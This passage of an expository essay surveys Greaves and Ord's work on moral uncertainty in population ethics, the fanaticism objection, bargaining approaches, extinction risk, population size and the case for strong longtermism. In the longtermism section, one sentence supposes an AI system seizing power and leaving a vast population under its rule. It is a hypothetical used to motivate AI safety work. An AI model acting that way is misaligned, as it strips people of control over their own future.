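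Greaves and Ord worked through three scenarios. In one, a person whose life is worth living but below the average joins an existing population. Suppose the newcomer is at level 10 and the average is 50. On the total view, this is a gain of 10 whatever the population's size. On the average view, it is a loss of 4 points if nine people already exist, but only 0.04 if 999 do. Presentists and necessitarians count no change. On these scales, even someone with credence 0.99 in the average view and 0.01 in the total view should favour the addition once the population reaches about 400. Compromise theories such as Ng's were meant to give the opposite result, with below-average additions welcome in small populations and unwelcome in large ones.

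In the extinction scenario, an action would make everyone now alive slightly better off but carry a small risk of ending humanity. Person-affecting views favour the action in proportion to the present benefit, however many people might live later. On the total view, each additional future life at risk strengthens the case against it. In the space settlement scenario, present people make a sacrifice so that new populations can live on other planets. The average view may favour or oppose this, depending on how good those lives would be, but there is a limit to how strongly it can oppose it, while the possible gain on the total view is unlimited.

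Strictly, the theory that prevails is usually a critical-level view. Greaves and Ord noted that credences in several such views have the same effect as their combined credence in a single view, whose critical level is the credence-weighted average of the originals. For example, credence 0.4 in the total view, which has a critical level of zero, and 0.1 in a view with critical level 50 has the same effect as credence 0.5 in a view with critical level 10. If future lives would be well above the combined level, the practical conclusions stand. If they would be below it, large numbers count against preserving or expanding the population, so the same reasoning favours extinction.

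The paper also leaves out several kinds of theory. It concerns only which outcomes are better, not whether we ought to bring about the best one, and it covers only theories on which we can measure how much better one outcome is than another. It sets aside actualism, which Greaves and Ord thought would complicate the analysis without changing the result. They thought it more serious that the paper excludes theories on which some outcomes are incomparable or "better than" runs in a circle, including those of Bader, Heyd and Temkin. People often defend the neutrality intuition by appealing to incomparability, so the result does not cover the views of some of the people most likely to resist it.

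A theory could avoid the result in the scenarios about extinction and space settlement only if it ranked the total view's choice as worse than the alternative by an amount that grew without limit as the numbers grew. Greaves and Ord doubted that any serious candidate does this, apart from critical-level views. Anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence, may be another exception. If each new life makes things worse by a fixed amount, the stakes on anti-natalism grow as fast as they do on the total view.

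### Are real populations large enough?

To find out whether this could affect real decisions, Greaves and Ord compared the total view with a person-affecting view, assuming that both attach the same value to benefits for existing people. They supposed that humanity could expect to last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that the present generation could give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime well-being to reduce the probability of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The sacrifice is equivalent to seven million lives, and the expected gain is 700 million lives. The net gain on the total view is therefore 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the total view determines the choice if one's credence in it is more than about 1 per cent of one's credence in the person-affecting view.

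The estimated ratio of gains to losses is far higher for space settlement, at 100 million to one. This assumes that settlement lowers present people's quality of life by 10 per cent for a century, but establishes populations on 100,000 new planets, each lasting 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half the quality of life. With only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, the ratio falls to about 50 to one, so a credence of around 2 per cent would still be enough to favour settlement.

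Greaves and Ord acknowledged that these numbers are guesses, and the estimate for extinction is sensitive to them. If the sacrifice reduced the risk by one in ten million instead, its losses would equal its benefits even on the total view. The result also depends on the choice of scale. Structural methods aim to give theories with equal credence equal influence, which makes it much harder for one theory to dominate. Greaves and Ord reported that one can still dominate under some of these methods in more complicated circumstances, but they did not publish the calculations.

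Pummer's case provides a further illustration, which is not in their paper. Suppose someone has credence 0.01 in the total view and 0.99 in a view that counts only present people, and that each present life has the same value on both. Preventing the attack instead of the malaria deaths costs 30 million present lives in expectation, on either view. The total view adds a 1 per cent chance of saving N future lives, so preventing the attack has the higher expected moral value if

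−30 million + 0.01 × 0.01 × N > 0

This is true once N is more than 300 billion. At seven billion people per century, that is about 4,300 years of human history. Over a million years there would be 70 trillion lives, and a credence of about one in 23,000 would be enough.

The argument also applies where nobody's survival is at stake. Pummer compared deworming pills that would improve the lives of 100 million existing people by 10 per cent with a climate policy that would do the same for 100 billion future people. Because the policy would change who is born, its benefits do not count on a strict person-affecting view. On the total view, they are a thousand times larger than those of deworming, so the argument favours the climate policy if one's credence in the total view is above 0.1 per cent.

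### Should a theory one hardly believes decide?

Many people will see this as a reason to reject the rule. Decision theorists use the word *fanaticism* for letting a tiny probability of enormous value determine a choice. The standard example is Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", in which an unarmed mugger promises any finite reward you name in return for your wallet. However little you believe the promise, some reward is large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

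Greaves and Ord accepted that such results can count against a rule. If someone is more than 99.9999 per cent sure that setting cats on fire for fun is extremely bad, a tiny credence that it is good should not decide what they do. But the mugger example is no reason to stop insuring our homes, even though the chance of ever making a claim may be well under 1 per cent. Greaves and Ord thought their three scenarios were more like insurance. Given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer's credence in the total and critical-level views should probably be at least 1 per cent. The recommendations are also not repugnant, since most people already think human extinction would be very bad.

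Greaves and Ord were less confident about another consequence of the rule. Given any credence above zero in the total or critical-level views, the rule implies the weaker repugnant conclusion that critical-level views face, in which lives are only just above the combined critical level. They conceded that this may well resemble the mugging, but thought that it justified only a limited change to the rule, affecting extreme cases. They also allowed that it was not unreasonable to reject the rule because of the three scenarios themselves, and offered no argument against doing so.

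The comparison with insurance works for Pummer's case at a credence of 1 per cent, but the rule also applies to much smaller credences. At a credence of one in a million, it favours preventing the attack once three quadrillion future lives are at stake, and the settlement estimate implies about 140 quadrillion. A defender who wants to apply the rule in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones must say where the boundary lies and why.

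One can instead accept fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that avoiding it has severe drawbacks, such as turning down attractive trade-offs and letting the ranking of our options depend on remote events our choice cannot affect, including some in ancient Egypt. This argument supports Greaves and Ord only if moral uncertainty works like uncertainty about facts, which some of their critics dispute.

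### Repairs and alternatives

Ord later joined William MacAskill and Krister Bykvist in defending a broader version of the rule, which averages the strength of our moral reasons for an option instead of the value of outcomes. Its defenders suggest borrowing whatever solution to fanaticism decision theorists eventually find. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) examines the main candidate solutions and finds problems with all of them. Requiring every theory to set an upper limit on value does not help, because the total view has no such limit and a person who is uncertain cannot rule it out.

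A more promising repair is to keep the theories as they are and add risk aversion, so that additional value counts for less and less. In Baker's example, a moderate theory with credence 0.99999 gives two options 10 and 5 points, and a fanatical theory with credence 0.00001 gives them 5 and 1,000,000. The simple average favours the second option, by about 15 to 10. If no score can count for more than 100, the first option wins, by about 10 to 5. But the cap hides differences that should matter. Suppose one theory favours an option by 100,000 points and another favours the alternative by 10,000. After the cap, both count for about 100, so a credence of 51 per cent in the second theory is enough to decide the choice. Baker adds that a morally uncertain person should also be uncertain whether this much caution is appropriate, and it is not clear how to resolve that uncertainty without the high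 stakes dominating again.

Another suggestion is to ignore theories that we know to be false. We may know that the mugger is lying, but Baker doubts that we know high-stakes moral theories, including the total view, to be false. Structural methods avoid fanaticism, but they ignore real differences in stakes. Under these methods, someone torn between Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the poor and a philosophy of taking it easy would have to give the two equal weight. Baker concludes that the rule is much less plausible than its rivals, though it could still be defended on the grounds that a non-fanatical decision theory might be correct even for people who are unsure of it.

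In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) proposes averaging how much a person would want an option if each theory were true, rather than how much value each theory assigns to it. The person's desires provide the common scale. Someone who would be only moderately more concerned about extinction if the total view were true need not let that view dominate their choice, however many future lives are at stake. But this makes the rational choice depend on how much the person cares about morality. Makins accepts this because the proposal concerns how to pursue one's aims rationally, and people may still deserve moral criticism for their aims. The proposal does not settle which outcome to regard as better, which is what Greaves and Ord wanted to know.

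Another objection is that the rule almost never permits more than one option. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, imagine a person who could sacrifice their own legs to save five strangers from a runaway trolley. The person is confident that the sacrifice is optional but gives some credence to a view that requires it. Unless the two options tie, the broader rule makes one of them the only appropriate choice. Kaczmarek and Lloyd would count reasons that require an act separately from reasons that merely justify it, which allows sacrifices to be optional. Greaves and Ord avoid this objection by ranking outcomes only, but it applies again when somebody uses the ranking to decide what people must give up for future generations.

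Other philosophers have abandoned averaging. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start from the intuition that a donor should divide money among causes in proportion to credence. If the money in Pummer's case could be divided, someone with credence 0.01 in the total view would spend 1 per cent of it on preventing the attack. But simple division can be wasteful. In one of their examples, a donor torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism could fund two extra births and two fewer, with no overall effect, even though malaria nets would be better than nothing on both theories. They therefore imagine representatives of the theories bargaining, and argue that the donor should buy the nets. The expected-value rule can also recommend the nets if the two theories have equal credence and equal stakes, so the example counts against simple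 division more than against averaging. Plant describes a larger practical difference in *Wheeling and dealing*, an earlier essay for the Happier Lives Institute. He thinks that averaging pushes us towards longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in many present decisions, whereas bargaining supports spreading resources across different moral outlooks.

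Greaves had already explored this alternative in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019), which uses a standard solution from bargaining theory. For each option, we take its gain over a fallback outcome according to each theory, raise that gain to the power of our credence in the theory, and multiply the results. Changing one theory's scale multiplies every option's score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and we need no exchange rate between theories. But it is unclear what the fallback should be, because theories do not literally negotiate and there is no actual outcome that would follow if they failed to agree.

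If there are only two options, the theories disagree, and the fallback is the worst result on each theory, the bargaining solution is a lottery that gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the theory favouring it. In Pummer's case, a person with credence 0.01 in the total view would prevent the attack with a probability of 1 per cent, whether 300 billion or 300 trillion future lives were at stake. This avoids fanaticism, but it ignores the difference in stakes that made averaging attractive. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule.

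## What did the work imply about human extinction and population size?

While directing the Leverhulme project, Greaves applied the theory to two practical questions in *Extinction risk and population ethics*, a 2016 lecture at CSER in Cambridge. She asked how bad it would be if humanity died out early, say within the next 100 to 200 years, and whether the world has too many people. Her list of possible causes of early extinction included asteroids, natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, synthetic biology and AI.

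### How bad would extinction be?

According to what Greaves called the *dismissive view*, extinction is bad only because of the suffering of those who go through it. The people who would have lived later never exist, so nobody loses those lives. The harm is then fairly moderate, and very small risks of extinction are not worth much worry. According to the *serious view*, the missing lives are an enormous further loss. Greaves illustrated this with a loss 100,000 times as great as the gain from making every life 10 per cent better for a century. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 would then be worth as much as that improvement.

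Greaves argued for the serious view by elimination. She rejected the average view because it implies the sadistic conclusion, and because it makes the value of creating someone today depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how well off they were. She then considered three ways of making the person-affecting view precise: adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, populations of different sizes are incomparable, or only present people matter. She had shown in a seminar the year before that each has an absurd consequence. That left the total view, which implies the repugnant conclusion. She did not reject it on those grounds, because the repugnant conclusion does not imply that we should in practice increase the population until lives are barely worth living, and rankings that avoid it tend to have worse problems. If the total view is true and future lives would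 be good on the whole, the serious view follows.

The argument therefore rests on the premise that no coherent person-affecting ranking exists and that the total view is the leading candidate. The three objections do not fully establish this. Broome showed that adding a person cannot always leave the world exactly as good as before, but presentism is consistent, even though its indifference between future bliss and future hell is a reason to disbelieve it. The slides also omit both harm-minimising theories such as Meacham's and critical-level views, on which the serious view is right only if future lives would be above the critical level. Greaves wrote at the end of the first part that the serious view "is correct", but in her conclusions she called it only "highly plausible". The weaker claim is easier to defend, and anyone who accepts the argument she made with Ord about moral uncertainty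 needs only a modest credence in the total view.

### Too many people, or too few?

Greaves defined a case for population reduction as an argument that the best number of people alive at one time, in the short to medium term, is lower than the number we are likely to get. Campaigners often start by arguing that if the supply of food, water and space is roughly fixed, each additional person leaves less for everyone else. The economist Bernard Gilland, for instance, suggested that the best diet probably includes 40 grams of animal protein a day. He reasoned that by this standard the world is overpopulated, because the average is only 29 grams.

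People dispute the claim that a larger population would leave each person with less, since an additional person also does additional work. Greaves's main objection was that arguments based on this claim assume the average view. On the total view, a larger population can be better even if each person has less, so showing that each would have less is not enough to persuade someone who holds that view. In *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?*, Ord (2014) had similarly complained that population ethics often considers the drawbacks of population growth while ignoring the benefits.

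A campaigner for a smaller population has to show someone who holds the total view that more people now would mean fewer or worse lives later. Extinction is the extreme case, because it prevents all later lives. On the total view, the most important question about population size may therefore be whether a larger population makes extinction more likely.

Greaves thought the effects through consumption were very unclear. A larger population might make each person richer through economies of scale, or poorer by spreading resources more thinly. A richer society might develop dangerous technologies sooner, but a poorer one might be more likely to go to war over scarce resources.

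She was more hopeful about an argument from *differential technological development*. If civilisation survives, people will probably develop every feasible technology in the end, but the order in which they do so can greatly affect the risk of extinction. It matters, for example, whether ways of making AI safe arrive before powerful AI does. Greaves extended this idea to institutions:

- Most extinction risks come from advances in science and technology, and good institutions reduce them.
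- Technological progress speeds up almost in proportion to population, because more people do more research each year.
- Institutional progress speeds up much less, because it depends more on the passing of time.
- A larger population therefore speeds up technology relative to institutions, which tends to increase the risk.

Suppose a dangerous technology would take 100 years to develop at the present population, and the institutions to control it would take 80. With twice the population, the technology might take 50 years and the institutions 70, which leaves 20 years of danger.

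In the lecture's abstract, Greaves called this argument "new (and tentative)", and on her last slide she said that it is not conclusive on its own. It considers only one factor and depends on a guess about how quickly institutions can adapt. In *Population as a global priority?* (2017), an unpublished piece for general readers, she found it unclear whether a larger population increases extinction risk. She added that there are more direct ways than reducing the population to help social progress keep up with technology.

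Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, argued that a simpler case for having fewer people, based on annual carbon emissions, is too quick. Annual emissions equal the number of people multiplied by income per person and by emissions per unit of income, so halving the population while keeping the rest fixed would halve emissions. But peak warming depends almost entirely on the total carbon dioxide people emit over all time, and hardly at all on how fast they emit it. If the same number of people lived over twice as many years, each with the same lifetime emissions, the annual rate would halve but the peak would be just as high. Greaves called this *population spreading*.

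Greaves rejected the argument that a later peak is better because humanity would enjoy a mild climate for longer. The argument ranks outcomes by the average quality of life at each moment, added up over time, and she considered that ranking absurd. If everyone alive has an excellent life, at a level between 100 and 110, the ranking implies that it would be better for everyone below 110 to die as soon as possible, since their deaths would raise the average. Giving future harms less weight does not show that a later peak is better either, because population spreading delays the good things in people's lives as much as the damage.

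Greaves nevertheless concluded that a smaller population would probably reduce the harm from climate change. Existing solar panels and wind turbines produce the same energy however many people share it, so a smaller population could meet more of its needs without fossil fuels. Slower warming would also give plants, animals and farmers more time to adapt. Tree species can migrate about one kilometre per decade and rodents about 12, while the climates they need may move 10 to 20 kilometres or more. The effect on clean-energy research is harder to judge. A smaller population could do more of its research in sequence and learn from earlier results, but a smaller share of its people might do research. Greaves thought total emissions would fall, but described this as a guess.

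Even if the guess is right, it does not show that a smaller population would be better overall. As Greaves mentioned at the end of the paper, if the date of extinction does not depend on population size, having more people alive at any one time means that more people live in total. *Optimum population size*, her chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of Population Ethics*, asked whether there are now too many people or too few, assuming that the total view is true. A range of models left the answer unclear.

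This uncertainty matters to charities too. In her 2015 talk *Repugnant Interventions*, Greaves examined the popular belief that saving children's lives and expanding family planning are both among the best uses of money. In her example, a couple who receive no help have six children, three of whom die in infancy. With both programmes, they have three children, all of whom survive. Three children grow up either way, so the only difference is that three short lives never happen. Greaves found it hard to see how that could be a top global priority.

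Greaves found the same tension in the published cost-benefit calculations. Those for malaria nets counted the years of life saved but not the effects of a larger population on other people, while those for family planning counted the effects on other people but not the years that the unconceived children would have lived. The neutrality intuition would justify this difference, because it treats a child's death as harming the child but sees no victim when a child is never conceived. But Greaves thought that intuition incoherent. On the total view, we have to compare the value of, say, 60 more years of life with the net harm those years would do to others. If the value is greater, we should fund the nets and probably not family planning. If the harm is greater, we should do the reverse. This comparison doesn't affect any case for family planning based on its benefits to the women who use it.

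### From extinction risk to longtermism

Greaves later defended a much broader claim with William MacAskill in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They argued that in the most important decisions people face today, including how to spend money and which career to choose, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and most of its benefits lie there. They used "the far future" to mean roughly everything more than a century away.

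Their benchmark for near-term good was malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compared this with three estimates of how many future lives we should expect. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ is equivalent to ten billion people per century on Earth for a million years. The higher estimates allow for other possibilities, such as settling space. For each $100 spent, they calculated benefits worth the following numbers of lives:

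| Use of the money | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the restricted estimate, only AI work does better than malaria nets, and its figures have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates, and said that the argument depends on how neglected the work was at the time.

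They conceded that if preventing extinction were the only way to improve the far future, their argument might depend on the total view or something similar. But an AI system that seized power, or a dictator who used one to rule indefinitely, might leave a vast population in existence, with lives that could go well or badly. Improving those lives is good even on many views on which adding happy people has no value. Improving them is also good even if the future will be bad on balance, whereas preventing extinction would then make things worse.

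A person-affecting theorist can object that steps to make AI safer will also change who is born. If the futures with and without those steps contain entirely different people, the safer one is not better for anyone. Greaves and MacAskill replied that a theory is implausible if it makes such futures incomparable. Theories like Meacham's, which match the people in one future with counterparts in the other, tend to agree with the total view about AI. Their reply still rejects some person-affecting views, but it requires only that a happy population is better than a miserable one made up of different people, which is a much weaker premise than the 2016 lecture needed.

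The argument is about which options are best, and a critic may accept it but deny that we must choose them. Andreas Mogensen's working paper *Staking our future*, which Rhys Southan summarised, challenges the inference from "this option is best" to "we must choose it", using the fact that our choices change who will exist.

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, includes both supporters and critics. Its first chapter after the introduction is a version of the strong longtermism paper. Several of the other 29 chapters return to the subjects of the 2016 lecture. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that in standard population models, reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears write about depopulation. Greaves and MacAskill had mentioned that low birth rates in rich societies might cause a long population decline,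 which would reduce the number of future people without any catastrophe.

Ord's chapter compares reducing risk with advancing progress. According to the *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters* on the Effective Altruism Forum, advancing progress in general can compete with reducing risk if value grows exponentially until humanity's end, but such growth is unlikely over the very long run. Speeding up progress in some areas relative to others has a better chance of competing. Greaves's argument about technology and institutions was based on the same idea.

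### What if the danger never passes?

Some people hesitate to work on extinction risk because they will almost certainly make no difference. In Wiblin and Harris's 2018 podcast episode, Greaves agreed that this work is a poor choice for anyone who wants to be confident of having an effect. But someone who is risk-averse about how well the world goes, rather than about their own contribution, gives more weight to avoiding terrible outcomes and so has more reason to reduce extinction risk.

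In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson proves several impossibility results about moral views that would reject longtermism even if we had promising ways to benefit vast numbers of future people. Wilkinson suspects that holding such a view has more serious drawbacks than accepting longtermism, and considers empirical objections to longtermism more promising.

David Thorstad has pressed one such objection, that the risk of extinction may continue after this century. If the risk is 10 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk then removes a 10 per cent chance of losing about ten centuries, which is a gain of about one century. If the risk is 1 per cent in every century, we remove a 1 per cent chance of losing about a hundred centuries, and again gain about one. That benefit is great but not astronomical. The objection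 also affects the example in Greaves and Ord's paper on moral uncertainty, in which a sacrifice equivalent to seven million lives produced an expected gain of 700 million. They assumed that humanity could expect to last a million years. With a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, the gain is only about seven million, no more than the sacrifice.

Greaves had noted in the climate paper that a background risk of extinction affects the calculation in the same way as giving less weight to later well-being. She and MacAskill accepted that even a modest annual discount on later well-being would defeat their argument. Whether continuing risk also defeats it depends on the numbers. With ten billion people per century and a constant risk of 1 per cent per century, we should expect about 10¹² future lives, a hundredth of the restricted estimate. If we divide the table's first column by 100, pandemic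 spending saves far fewer lives than malaria nets, but AI work still saves about one life per $100, 40 times as many as the nets. At a risk of 10 per cent per century, AI work saves about 0.1 lives per $100, four times as many as the nets. The argument can therefore hold even with considerable continuing risk, but only by relying on the AI figures.

A defender can also reply that the risk may fall, for instance if institutions catch up with technology. Even a small chance of this matters, because Greaves and MacAskill use the expected number of future lives, and one very long possible future can dominate that average. Someone might be 99 per cent sure that the risk will stay at 10 per cent per century, but leave a 1 per cent chance that it will almost vanish after this century and that humanity will last another million years. If humanity survives this century, that person should expect it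 to last about 110 more centuries, rather than the ten expected if the risk were certain to stay at 10 per cent. A critic who rejects this reply has to be very confident that the risk will never fall. But about nine-tenths of the expected future then comes from a scenario with a 1 per cent chance, so the defender needs an answer to the charge of fanaticism.
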